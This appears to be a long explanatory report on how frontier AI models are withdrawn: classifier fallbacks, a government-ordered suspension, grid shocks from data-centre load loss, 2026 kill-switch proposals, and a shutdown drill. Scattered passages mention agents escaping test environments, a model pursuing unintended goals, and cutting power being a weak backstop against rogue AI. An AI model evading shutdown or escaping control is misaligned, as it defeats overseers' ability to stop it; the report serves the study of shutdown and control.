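### Why Fable 5 depends on an older model

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions never needed this fallback. It said this arrangement let it release Fable 5 sooner, with classifiers so broad that they also catch many harmless requests.

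The switch is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells API customers to set it up themselves. The built-in version works only on Anthropic's API and its platform at Amazon, so customers elsewhere have to add the retry to their own software. If they don't, their users get a refusal, which the API returns as a successful response, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A monitoring system that counts only errors would not detect the missing fallback.

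The fallback would not have helped when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. According to UK AISI's guide to its testing software, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the fallback. A customer who wanted Opus 4.8 to take over when Fable 5 was unavailable needed a separate rule.

The same guide once listed Opus 4.8 as the only model that could take Fable 5's blocked requests. Anthropic promises not to retire Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027, and its *Claude Fable 5* gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5. If Anthropic had kept the original arrangement and retired both models on their earliest possible dates, Fable 5 would have had no fallback for its last 12 days.

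The classifiers are separate systems, so they would still block Fable 5 from answering dangerous requests if Anthropic retired Opus 4.8. The retirement would affect safety indirectly, because broad classifiers are easier to accept when a blocked user still gets a good answer from another model. Without that second model, every blocked request would end in a refusal, including false alarms, and customers would press Anthropic to make the classifiers less strict.

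Anthropic has since removed the immediate problem. Its *Fallback credit* lists both Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Fable 5, and customers can now let Anthropic choose the model instead of naming one in their software. However, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5, but not Opus 4.8, among the models whose classifiers can decline a request this way. Opus 5 may therefore also decline some requests that Fable 5 has declined and Opus 4.8 would have answered.

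Engineers should choose a replacement for Opus 4.8 carefully because a fallback model receives the requests that a classifier has flagged. A more capable model could give dangerous help that Opus 4.8 could not, unless it has strong safeguards of its own. Engineers should test it on blocked requests, since ordinary traffic contains too few of them. They also need a second fallback ready before an emergency, because an order against Opus 4.8 in June would have removed Fable 5's only fallback within hours.

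### Weeks or months of notice

Three days after the suspension, Anthropic retired another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose customers had known the date for two months. The table compares the June order with that retirement and two other planned withdrawals.

| Withdrawal | Notice |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by government order | Less than 90 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary retirement | 62 days |
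| OpenAI's models in Cursor, after a change of owner | 76 days, as planned |
| Claude at the US Defense Department, after a contract dispute | The remaining months of the contract |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates. When the company gave notice in September 2026 that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, it named Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Customers had 61 days to compare the two models and change their software.

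Cursor is a programming tool that offers AI models from outside suppliers. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought the company, and proposed 12 November as the date. Whether or not OpenAI kept to that date, advance notice like this gives Cursor's engineers time to find every feature that calls an OpenAI model and try a substitute. They could switch OpenAI's models off for a few users in September and restore them if something broke, which nobody could do with Fable 5 on 12 June.

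The Defense Department's case began when Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

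Reports differ on what the designation required. According to Kahn, the military had to stop using the models, and contractors could not use them in government work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump’s Model Meddling is Targeted* cites a broader restriction from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* reports that the blacklisting was due to take effect later in the year. In June, Anthropic was still challenging the designation in federal court.

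Hegseth also said that Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for the rest of its contract, until the department found a "better and more patriotic" replacement. The department was not ready to stop using a supplier it had called a security risk. Continuing the service may have been a sensible way to avoid disrupting military work, but it is hard to reconcile with the risk being urgent.

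A long notice period suits a commercial dispute better than the withdrawal of a dangerous model. If a jailbreak really lets attackers break into power stations, 60 days of notice gives them another 60 days to use it. Customers who rely on a powerful model therefore need a substitute they have already tested, because they will have the least time to find one when the reason for withdrawal is most serious.

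### The suspension and the four tests

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic shut down the right models. It also had to remove them from other companies' clouds, and Amazon confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited by The Indian Express. Anthropic does not say in its statements when each platform complied. The shutdown was broader than the order required, because it also cut off American users whom the government had not asked Anthropic to exclude.

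The second test is whether anything else stopped. Anthropic said its other models stayed available, so users could move to Opus 4.8. Unlike a power failure, a withdrawal leaves the accelerators working. Engineers can load an older model on them to handle the extra traffic, provided that its weights and software are ready for those chips.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate misuse, then deletes it in almost all cases. Records from launch day were due to be deleted around 9 July, about a week after Fable 5 returned. If the dispute had lasted until mid-July, the company could have lost most of the evidence of how people had used the model before the order, unless someone had stopped the deletion. An operator who suspends a model for safety reasons should pause deletion of these records on the same day, if privacy law allows it.

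Fable 5 started again after almost 19 days. Anthropic reported no technical trouble with the restart, which was delayed by the wait for government permission. On 18 June, the House members had asked Lutnick which criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide. Eight days later, he approved the partial return of Mythos 5 because he judged its safeguards appropriate, but he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

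Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The scale could help a company and a government agree on how serious a report is before either acts. The outline Anthropic published on 30 June sets no score at which a company should withdraw a model or may restore it.

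## Northern Virginia, 2024: what happens when large computing sites leave the grid at once

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 without switching off its accelerators. Switching them off too would affect the power grid, because power stations must match their output to demand from second to second. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia switched to their own backup power and suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) from the grid, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The grid's operators had not expected this.

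NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, gives the most detailed account in its *Incident Review*. It found that all the lost load came from data centres, but did not say how much of that load was for AI, and did not name Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid there and in neighbouring states, places the event in the area of the utility Dominion, and Reuters traced it to a line near Fairfax, according to Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts*.

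### Six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second. Many such faults are brief, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so the switches then reconnect the line in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent. The switches at each end reconnected the line three times, and voltage in the area dipped each time.

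| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnect together |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | One end reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end reconnects |

During the dips, voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid, while the utility's equipment worked as designed and disconnected no customers.

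A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that takes over the moment the voltage drops. Most kinds use batteries and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Another kind uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to switch it back by hand. Some data centres also have a control that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it keeps the site on backup power until somebody reconnects it manually. In the 2024 Northern Virginia event, about 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

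The counter makes sense for a single building, since a supply that has failed three times in a minute may well fail again. But one broken part could cause the utility's switches to produce three dips in 16 seconds. By NERC's timings, delaying the second round of attempts to restore the line by 45 seconds would have narrowly avoided three dips in any one minute. The delay would also have kept the line out of service longer after faults that a second attempt can clear. NERC advises utilities to consider these loads when they set the timing.

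With the load gone, power stations were producing too much power. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, so operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid's reliability.

### Why the operators did not know

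Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but no single customer in this event was that big. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 data-centre loads at 25 to 30 substations, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW. Similar settings made the data centres act like one very large customer. The slides show that NERC's investigators were puzzled about why the load had not returned to the grid, and that they learned about the counter in a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry group.

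The settings belonged to the customers, and NERC's reliability standards did not cover data centres. Utilities had not collected information about the settings. NERC (2026) later acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted these losses. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had the same difficulty. In *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, Gravois (2025) found that similar dips made some large sites shed far more load than others, and suspected that protection systems "not visible to ERCOT" were the cause. ERCOT also had no formal process for requesting information from such customers, Gravois noted.

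Data centres had little reason to raise the matter. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a switch to backup power counts as a success inside the building. Companies also reused designs across campuses, so the sites tended to disconnect together. Nobody had compared the utilities' reconnection timings with the data centres' counters, though each side knew its own, so the grid's dependence on these customers staying connected remained hidden.

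### A larger repeat

Dominion's area lost about 1,500 MW of load again in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 it lost about 3,800 MW, the largest such event PJM had experienced. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings. A wire had pulled free of an overheated sleeve, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and the switches again tried to reconnect a line with a permanent fault.

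About 2,970 MW of load left the grid 24 seconds after the first fault. According to Dominion, this raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 MW more to disconnect. If so, data centres that leave the grid can cause others to leave. But the sequence needs checking, because PJM's figures show almost the whole drop happening nearly a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second loss.

Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes. Customers returned to the grid within half an hour, much faster than in 2024. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

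Even the possibility of such a loss reduces how much power an area can export, because the power lines out of it need spare capacity for the electricity that local customers would stop using if they disconnected. According to ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*, ERCOT has lowered the limits on some lines for this reason, which forces power stations that send electricity through them to produce less.

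### How fast the frequency rises

The generators in conventional power stations store energy as they spin. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines keep pushing as hard as before, and the surplus makes them spin faster. The stored energy is E = ½Jω², where ω is the speed of rotation and J depends on the mass of the rotating parts and how far it lies from the axis. A surplus ΔP increases E at the rate Jω × dω/dt. Since Jω equals 2E/ω, and frequency is proportional to speed:

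initial rate of frequency change = f0 × ΔP / (2E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency. Suppose a 60 Hz grid stores 200 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), enough to supply one gigawatt for 200 seconds, and loses 1 GW of load:

60 × 1 / (2 × 200) = 0.15 Hz per second

A conventional generator typically stores energy equal to two to six seconds of its full output. PJM was supplying about 100 GW on the morning of 22 July 2026. If all of it had come from such generators, they would have stored roughly 200 to 600 GW·s. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains that wind, solar and batteries reduce that figure. But PJM is only one part of a much larger eastern grid. The table uses 1,000 GW·s as a round figure for a large grid.

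| Load lost at once | Rate at 200 GW·s | Rate at 1,000 GW·s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW (Virginia, 2024) | 0.23 Hz per second | 0.05 Hz per second |
| 2 GW (one large AI campus) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 3.8 GW (Virginia, 2026) | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 10 GW (the largest AI campuses) | 1.50 | 0.30 |

The campus sizes come from *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which gives a range of 300 MW to 10 GW for AI training sites and describes 2 GW sites as partly operational. The calculation covers only the first moment, before power stations cut their output, and assumes all the load disconnects at once.

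Actual events confirm that grid size matters. In December 2022, Texas, which has a much smaller, separate grid, lost about 1,560 MW of demand, mostly from oil and gas sites and other industry. Gravois reports that frequency rose to 60.235 Hz, five times the rise in Virginia for almost the same loss, and that some power stations also shut down. The peak also depends on how fast power stations respond, so it does not measure stored energy directly. ERCOT puts the largest sudden loss its grid can withstand at 3,200 MW, less than Virginia lost in 2026. Four groups of large sites in Texas could exceed that limit if they used all the power ERCOT has approved for them, although none was doing so when ERCOT assessed them.

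### Training and serving

Training a large model can disturb the grid even when nothing has gone wrong. Thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100 chip's power use falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when it pauses. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so the demand from 50,000 of them training together could fall by 28 MW within milliseconds and then jump back. The swings at the largest sites can reach hundreds of megawatts, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026).

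Repeated swings can also strain the shafts of nearby generators. ERCOT (2026) has proposed a limit on how much large computing sites may vary their demand, partly to protect generators. AI companies also have a reason to solve the problem, since the swings can damage their own power equipment. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on stabilising the power use of training sites, written jointly by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

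*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software remedy, a program that draws up to 800 watts during gaps in training, and reports that it removed the pulses completely on one large cluster. *EasyRider* instead puts energy storage in each rack, which spreads a sudden change over 30 seconds or more. When a job crashes or somebody stops it, demand falls and stays down. Software on the same machines may have stopped as well, but storage in the rack could still soften the drop.

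Serving users draws steadier power because their requests arrive at different times. If the power use of 10,000 servers varies by 30 percent each, independently, their total typically varies by about 0.3 percent. Demand still rises and falls over the day, but power stations have hours to adjust. Demand on the grid drops suddenly, however, if an operator stops every server at once or a voltage dip switches them all to backup power.

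### Cutting the supply may not stop the site

In both July events, data centres left the grid and kept running. If a government ordered a utility to disconnect an AI site, the grid could therefore suddenly lose the load without stopping the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) gives backup power as one reason why cutting the grid supply is "at best a weak backstop". The paper adds that serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so a model could run at many smaller and less visible sites.

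Backup power can fail, as it did at Cloudflare's building in Oregon, and generators eventually need more fuel, but an authority cannot reliably predict when either problem will stop the computers.

Grid operators already treat data centres' backup power as a way to relieve the grid while the sites stay open. On 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, PJM warned large customers that it might tell them to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. It did not have to, according to ReliabilityFirst. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) notes that a federal emergency order covered the use of such generators later that month. An order to leave the grid does not require a data centre to stop computing, so its operator should prepare separately for an order to stop computing.

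### Rules on staying connected and on leaving

Two kinds of rule are developing. Ride-through rules require a site to stay connected during a brief disturbance, and curtailment rules require it to use less power when the grid is short of supply. Ramp limits, which set how fast demand may change, matter for both.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NERC alert, May 2026 | Get utilities to collect backup settings, reconnection times and ramp rates, and to test new sites | Voluntary, but utilities had to report back by 3 August |
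| Texas ride-through rule | Make large computing sites stay connected through specified voltage dips | In force since 1 August 2026 |
| Federal order to NERC, July 2026 | Produce the first mandatory standards for computing loads | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| National ride-through minimum | Set the disturbances every covered site must withstand | Expected in 2027 |
| PJM curtailment plan | Cut supply to new large sites that bring no power of their own when capacity is short | Proposed |

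NERC issued its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) after finding in a survey that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. The alert went to utilities and grid operators, which then have to get the settings from data centres. According to NERC (2026), the Texas rule covers sites of at least 75 MW where computing makes up at least half of the demand. The dates for Texas come from Savalia, and the curtailment plan comes from EUCI's *Facing economic capacity and regulatory pressures PJM offers new policies*.

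Small sites may be exempt from the national rules. NERC's May draft covered sites of 20 MW or more, but by August Wharton was giving a threshold of 50 MW. The loads that disconnected in 2024 averaged about 25 MW, but some were probably parts of larger sites, so the average does not show how many would be exempt. Exempt sites with the same settings could still disconnect together.

Data centres also have a case against strict rules on staying connected. Savalia says that staying connected lets a disturbance reach further into the building, and that some existing equipment cannot do it. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers can be very expensive. He still wants companies to drop the counters and share their settings, partly because regulators will otherwise assume the worst. When a site's settings are unknown, ERCOT assumes by default that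 the site will disconnect if voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will not reconnect. Every dip in 2024 was deeper and longer than that.

### What a staged shutdown would look like

No rule in the table describes how to switch off a large AI site on purpose. The Virginia events and the work on training suggest a procedure:

1. The operator tells the grid operator how much load will leave, from where and how soon. If several companies have to stop at once, the grid operator sets the order.
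2. Engineers drain the site and stop the model, after saving the progress of any training if there is time.
3. Power use falls in steps. At 50 MW a minute, a 1 GW site takes 20 minutes, and each step would change the frequency of the 200 GW·s grid by only 0.0075 Hz per second at first.
4. Cooling, monitoring and the control plane stay on until the accelerators are off.
5. The site returns in steps too, after the grid operator agrees. NERC warns that a large load that comes back suddenly can cause problems of its own.

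Engineers can stop a model that is doing harm in seconds and keep power demand up by giving the chips meaningless calculations while power stations adjust. The program that smooths training power already does something similar. This would not be safe if an attacker or the model itself might control the machines, because the chips would have to stay on. In that case, the operator would have to cut power to the computers at once and accept the shock to the grid.

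The shock from a single site would probably be tolerable in a large grid. PJM absorbed an unannounced loss of 3.8 GW, nearly twice the size of a 2 GW campus. In Texas, or if many sites stopped together, an equally hasty shutdown could force power stations offline and cut off electricity to people who have nothing to do with AI. An operator can rehearse most of the procedure on a small part of one site by lowering that part's power at the planned rate and checking with the utility that the backup system does not take over.

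## The 2026 kill-switch proposals, and what a test of one would have to show

In 2026, members of Congress and California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models on demand. This ability is usually called a kill switch, a term that "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as Newsom says in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. A kill switch could be a command that suspends one account or a breaker that cuts off a data centre. None of the measures had become law by mid-November. They differ in whether a company would have to prove that its switch works.

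### A House bill with no duty to test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies will reach the revenue threshold, so businesses that only use such a system should have little to fear.

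Under the text that the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, published in July, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules. These would require each company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. Stop the model from answering.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The text does not explain how the fourth differs from the first. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

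The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, and a model pursuing a goal nobody intended. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". It could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The text has no procedure for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

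After the company confirmed that it had complied, the department would have to verify this by an audit, an inspection or similar means. The bill requires no earlier test, so a switch could first be fully tested during a disaster. The department could still require tests in its rules, or recommend them in the voluntary standards that the bill requires it to publish.

One clause weakens the incentive to test. Under it, a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly protects a company that finds a fault during its own drill, but a company that had never tested its switch could discover the fault when an order arrived and still claim the 30 days. With a maximum fine of $20 million a day for disobeying an order, the clause could save that company as much as $600 million.

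The bill's definition of an incident also has a gap, because it excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), lawmakers supported their case with a breach involving OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That breach grew out of a test, so the exclusion might cover it. A court might decide that the exclusion ends when a model gets out of its test environment, but the text contains no such limit.

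The bill is H.R. 9917, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and others at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also cites a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Thomas Kean among the proposals to require a switch. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

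### California's order and the recommendations that followed

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). On 18 September 2026 he reopened the question with an executive order that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not itself require any company to install a kill switch.

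Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom's order asked for recommendations on a kill switch, with an independent verification organisation (an outside body that assesses AI systems) checking its effectiveness on an ongoing basis. The agencies also had to assess whether such a switch was technically feasible, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the four experts who advised the agencies, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field.

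Recommendations described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

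UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Anadolu news agency, gives the conditions for a shutdown order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. The House bill allows an order only after a covered incident has occurred, even if it harmed nobody. The California plan would let officials act on evidence that a catastrophe is imminent, and it says when a shutdown should end, which the House bill does not.

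The value of a demonstration would depend on what the company has to shut down. A company could switch off one test server in front of an auditor, but that would show almost nothing about a model that runs in several regions and on other companies' clouds. Auditors may also hesitate to demand more. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. One of the recommendations is that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

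California has no kill-switch bill yet. Legislators can introduce one from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign it. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations. A requirement to have kill switches verified could not work until some organisations meet those criteria.

### What European banks already have to test

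The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to do this kind of testing since January 2025. They must record which of their activities depend on which computer systems and outside suppliers. They must also test their recovery plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest firms must include a switch from their main systems to their backups in those tests.

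A firm that relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function also needs a plan for leaving that supplier, and has to test the plan. As a last resort, regulators can order firms to suspend their use of a supplier that the EU has designated as critical.

DORA puts the duty on the customer, while the American proposals put it on the provider. Each party can find faults that the other would miss. A bank can check whether its staff and software can manage without a particular model, which the model's developer cannot do for it. But the bank cannot easily find out whether its chosen substitute depends on the same login database or cloud region as the original.

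The two kinds of test also assume different amounts of time. A bank that changes supplier may have months to move its data, while Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to withdraw Claude Fable 5, so the yearly switchover is better preparation for a shutdown order than the exit plan. DORA also requires only that exit plans be "sufficiently tested", and a discussion around a table could meet that requirement.

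### Who can carry out a stop

Both American plans address the AI company, but Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the organisation with technical control of a switch may not be the one that developed or owns the model. They describe several levels at which someone could intervene, each with narrow and broad options. At the network level, for example, an operator could block one address or cut the connections between many. The table applies this idea to a large chat service. Its first two rows draw on how companies such as Anthropic serve their models.

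| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Suspend one account | Refuse every login and API key | The AI company, and each cloud platform for its own customers |
| Model | Withdraw one version | Stop every version | The AI company and each cloud platform that runs the model |
| Network | Block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network operators, such as Cloudflare |
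| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Whoever runs the building or the cloud |

A broader stop usually does more collateral damage, but a narrower one may not be enough. An AI company can close the account of a criminal who is misusing a hosted model. But if an agent has escaped its test environment and is running on machines the company does not control, closing accounts may achieve nothing, and several network and hardware owners may have to act together.

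An official who issues an order therefore has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. The official also needs a way to check that the measure worked. Looking up contacts during the incident would delay the response. The House bill could apply to a cloud company that earned enough from the model, but probably not to a network operator or a data centre's landlord.

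### The case for a mandate, and what a sudden stop would cost

The sponsors argue that companies are releasing increasingly capable models and autonomous agents, so somebody must be able to slow or stop one that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

OpenAI's outage of December 2024 supports the case for a legal duty in a way the sponsors may not have considered. Engineers knew within minutes which program to remove but could not remove it for more than an hour, even though the company was losing customers every minute. A company has less commercial reason to prepare for stopping a model that works well and earns money while it does harm, and a legal duty would give it another reason to prepare.

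The main objection concerns the people and businesses that depend on the model. TechRepublic says the House bill raises concerns about business continuity. But some businesses want to be able to stop a model themselves and, according to TechTarget, are already adding terms such as a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers.

There is little evidence about how much damage a sudden stop would do, because customers had used Fable 5, the nearest case, for only three days.

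A switch also creates a new way for a service to fail. An attacker who gets control of it, or forges a government order, could take down every product that uses the model. So could an engineer who types the wrong command, which is how Facebook went down in 2021.

These are good reasons to limit how broad a stop can be, protect the stop command and give customers a tested alternative. They are weaker reasons to have no switch, because a company without one might have to cut power to a whole building to stop one model. Drills also reduce the harm to dependent users. If a company regularly withdraws a model for ten minutes, its customers learn which of their products fail, as other teams at Google did when Chubby went offline.

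### A drill for an invented service

Suppose a company serves a chat model and a travel-booking agent from three regions. North and East use NVIDIA GPUs, and West uses Google's TPUs. Each region has 1,000 servers and uses half its capacity at peak times. An older model serves as the fallback, and a cloud provider also sells the current model to its own customers.

The drill below has six steps, starting with the safest. The limits are only examples, and the company would set its own before starting.

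| Step | What engineers measure | What ends or pauses the drill | Dependency that could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Share of the programs in network records that are also on the list | A program with no known owner | A monthly billing job that calls the model |
| 2. Table-top exercise | Time until somebody with authority gives the command | No authorised person can be reached | One employee holds the only key |
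| 3. Partial drain of East | Errors and response times in all three regions | Errors above 0.5 percent for two minutes | Agents whose notes exist only on East's disks |
| 4. Full disconnection of East | Failed requests, missing data, load on the other regions | Errors above 1 percent for two minutes, or any lost conversation | A classifier in East that checks West's answers |
| 5. Stop of one model version | Time from the order to the last answer anywhere | Another version stops, or a payment goes missing | A copy at the cloud provider |
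| 6. Cold start of East | Time to the first checked answer, and to normal load | Any answer that skips the classifier | Model weights that exist only in North |

To check the inventory, engineers compare it with at least a month of network records. If the records show 400 programs that call the model and the inventory lists 372 of them, it is 93 percent complete, and somebody has to find out what the other 28 do. The inventory also needs entries that don't appear in network records, such as the cloud provider's emergency number and the contract terms that let the company use it.

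The table-top exercise, which does not touch any servers, begins with a phone call at three in the morning from someone who claims to represent the government and orders a shutdown. The night engineer has to establish whether the order is genuine, what it covers and who may carry it out. If the engineer can verify the order only by calling a lawyer who is asleep, the company has found that its shutdown process depends on reaching that lawyer.

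The partial drain moves 5 percent of East's traffic, then 25 percent. Ordinary chats should move easily if their text is in a shared database. An agent halfway through a booking is harder to move because it may have stored its list of completed steps on the server where it was running.

For the full disconnection, engineers drain the rest of East's traffic, then block every connection between East and the other regions. Each of the others should then be about 75 percent busy. Even at that load, the mix of chips creates a problem. If engineers have prepared the safety classifier only for GPUs, West has to send its answers elsewhere for checking. The drill shows whether West, with East gone, fails open and releases unchecked answers or fails closed and withholds them.

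The company should repeat this step for North and West. Testing only East would miss anything that runs only in North, possibly including the stop command itself. Engineers also need a way to reconnect a region without using anything inside it, and they should test it before they block the network.

### Stopping one version everywhere

The fifth step comes closest to what a government order would require. Withdrawing the current model from every customer for a test would be expensive, so the company can instead release a second copy under a separate version name. The copy goes through the normal release system to all three regions and the cloud provider and receives 1 percent of traffic for a week. It then has to stop immediately, without finishing the requests in progress.

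The team times the stop by sending the copy requests every ten seconds from outside accounts in each region and at the cloud provider. The clock starts when the order arrives and stops when the last reply reaches any of these accounts. A control panel that lists the copy as stopped is not enough, because it may not cover the provider's servers or overnight jobs. Engineers should also check the machines directly, since the copy could be closed to customers and still be running internal tasks.

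The team then triggers the next automatic deployment on a few machines to confirm that the copy stays off, which OpenAI's faulty settings did not do in July 2026. A day later, the team checks for requests that still specify the copy by name.

A test with 1 percent of traffic cannot show whether the fallback has enough capacity for everyone. Suppose engineers never prepared the older model for West's TPUs. When the current model stops, West's 1,000 servers would have nothing to run, and North and East would have to handle all the traffic. At today's peak, each would be 75 percent busy. If traffic grew until each region was normally 70 percent busy, North and East would need 105 percent of their capacity, and the company would have to turn users away. Before the drill, engineers can check whether the older model works on TPUs by running it on a few servers in West.

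### Payments and other unfinished actions

Stopping an agent partway through booking a trip can leave a customer with a paid hotel and no flight, whereas stopping a chat model just leaves a sentence incomplete. The House bill would require a company to tell users about an order, but it has no rule for actions the company's agents have already started.

The hardest case is an action whose result the service has not recorded. Suppose an agent sends a payment, and the company stops the agent before it records the bank's reply. An agent that takes over finds no record of the payment and may send it again.

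The number of such payments depends on how long the gap lasts. Suppose 20,000 bookings are in progress, each takes ten minutes and includes one payment, and three seconds pass between sending the payment and recording the reply. At any moment, the expected number of payments in the gap is:

20,000 × 3 / 600 = 100

If engineers block new payments first and wait ten seconds before they stop the model, nearly all 100 payments can finish. That delay is reasonable for most orders. If the agent is making the harmful payments, the company should withdraw its access to the bank immediately and sort out the unfinished payments afterwards.

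The company can prepare for a sudden stop in three ways. Before each payment, the agent's software writes down what it is about to do, in a database that will survive the stop. It also gives the payment a unique number, so that a bank whose system supports this can recognise a repeat and refuse to pay twice. After the stop, an ordinary program, with no AI model in it, goes through the list:

1. It cancels actions that had not started.
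2. It asks the bank or airline about any action with an unknown result.
3. It passes anything still unclear to a person.

The repair program needs permission to query the bank after the agent has lost its access. If both use the same password, withdrawing the agent's access also disables the repair program. This dependency is easy to miss because the repair program is normally idle.

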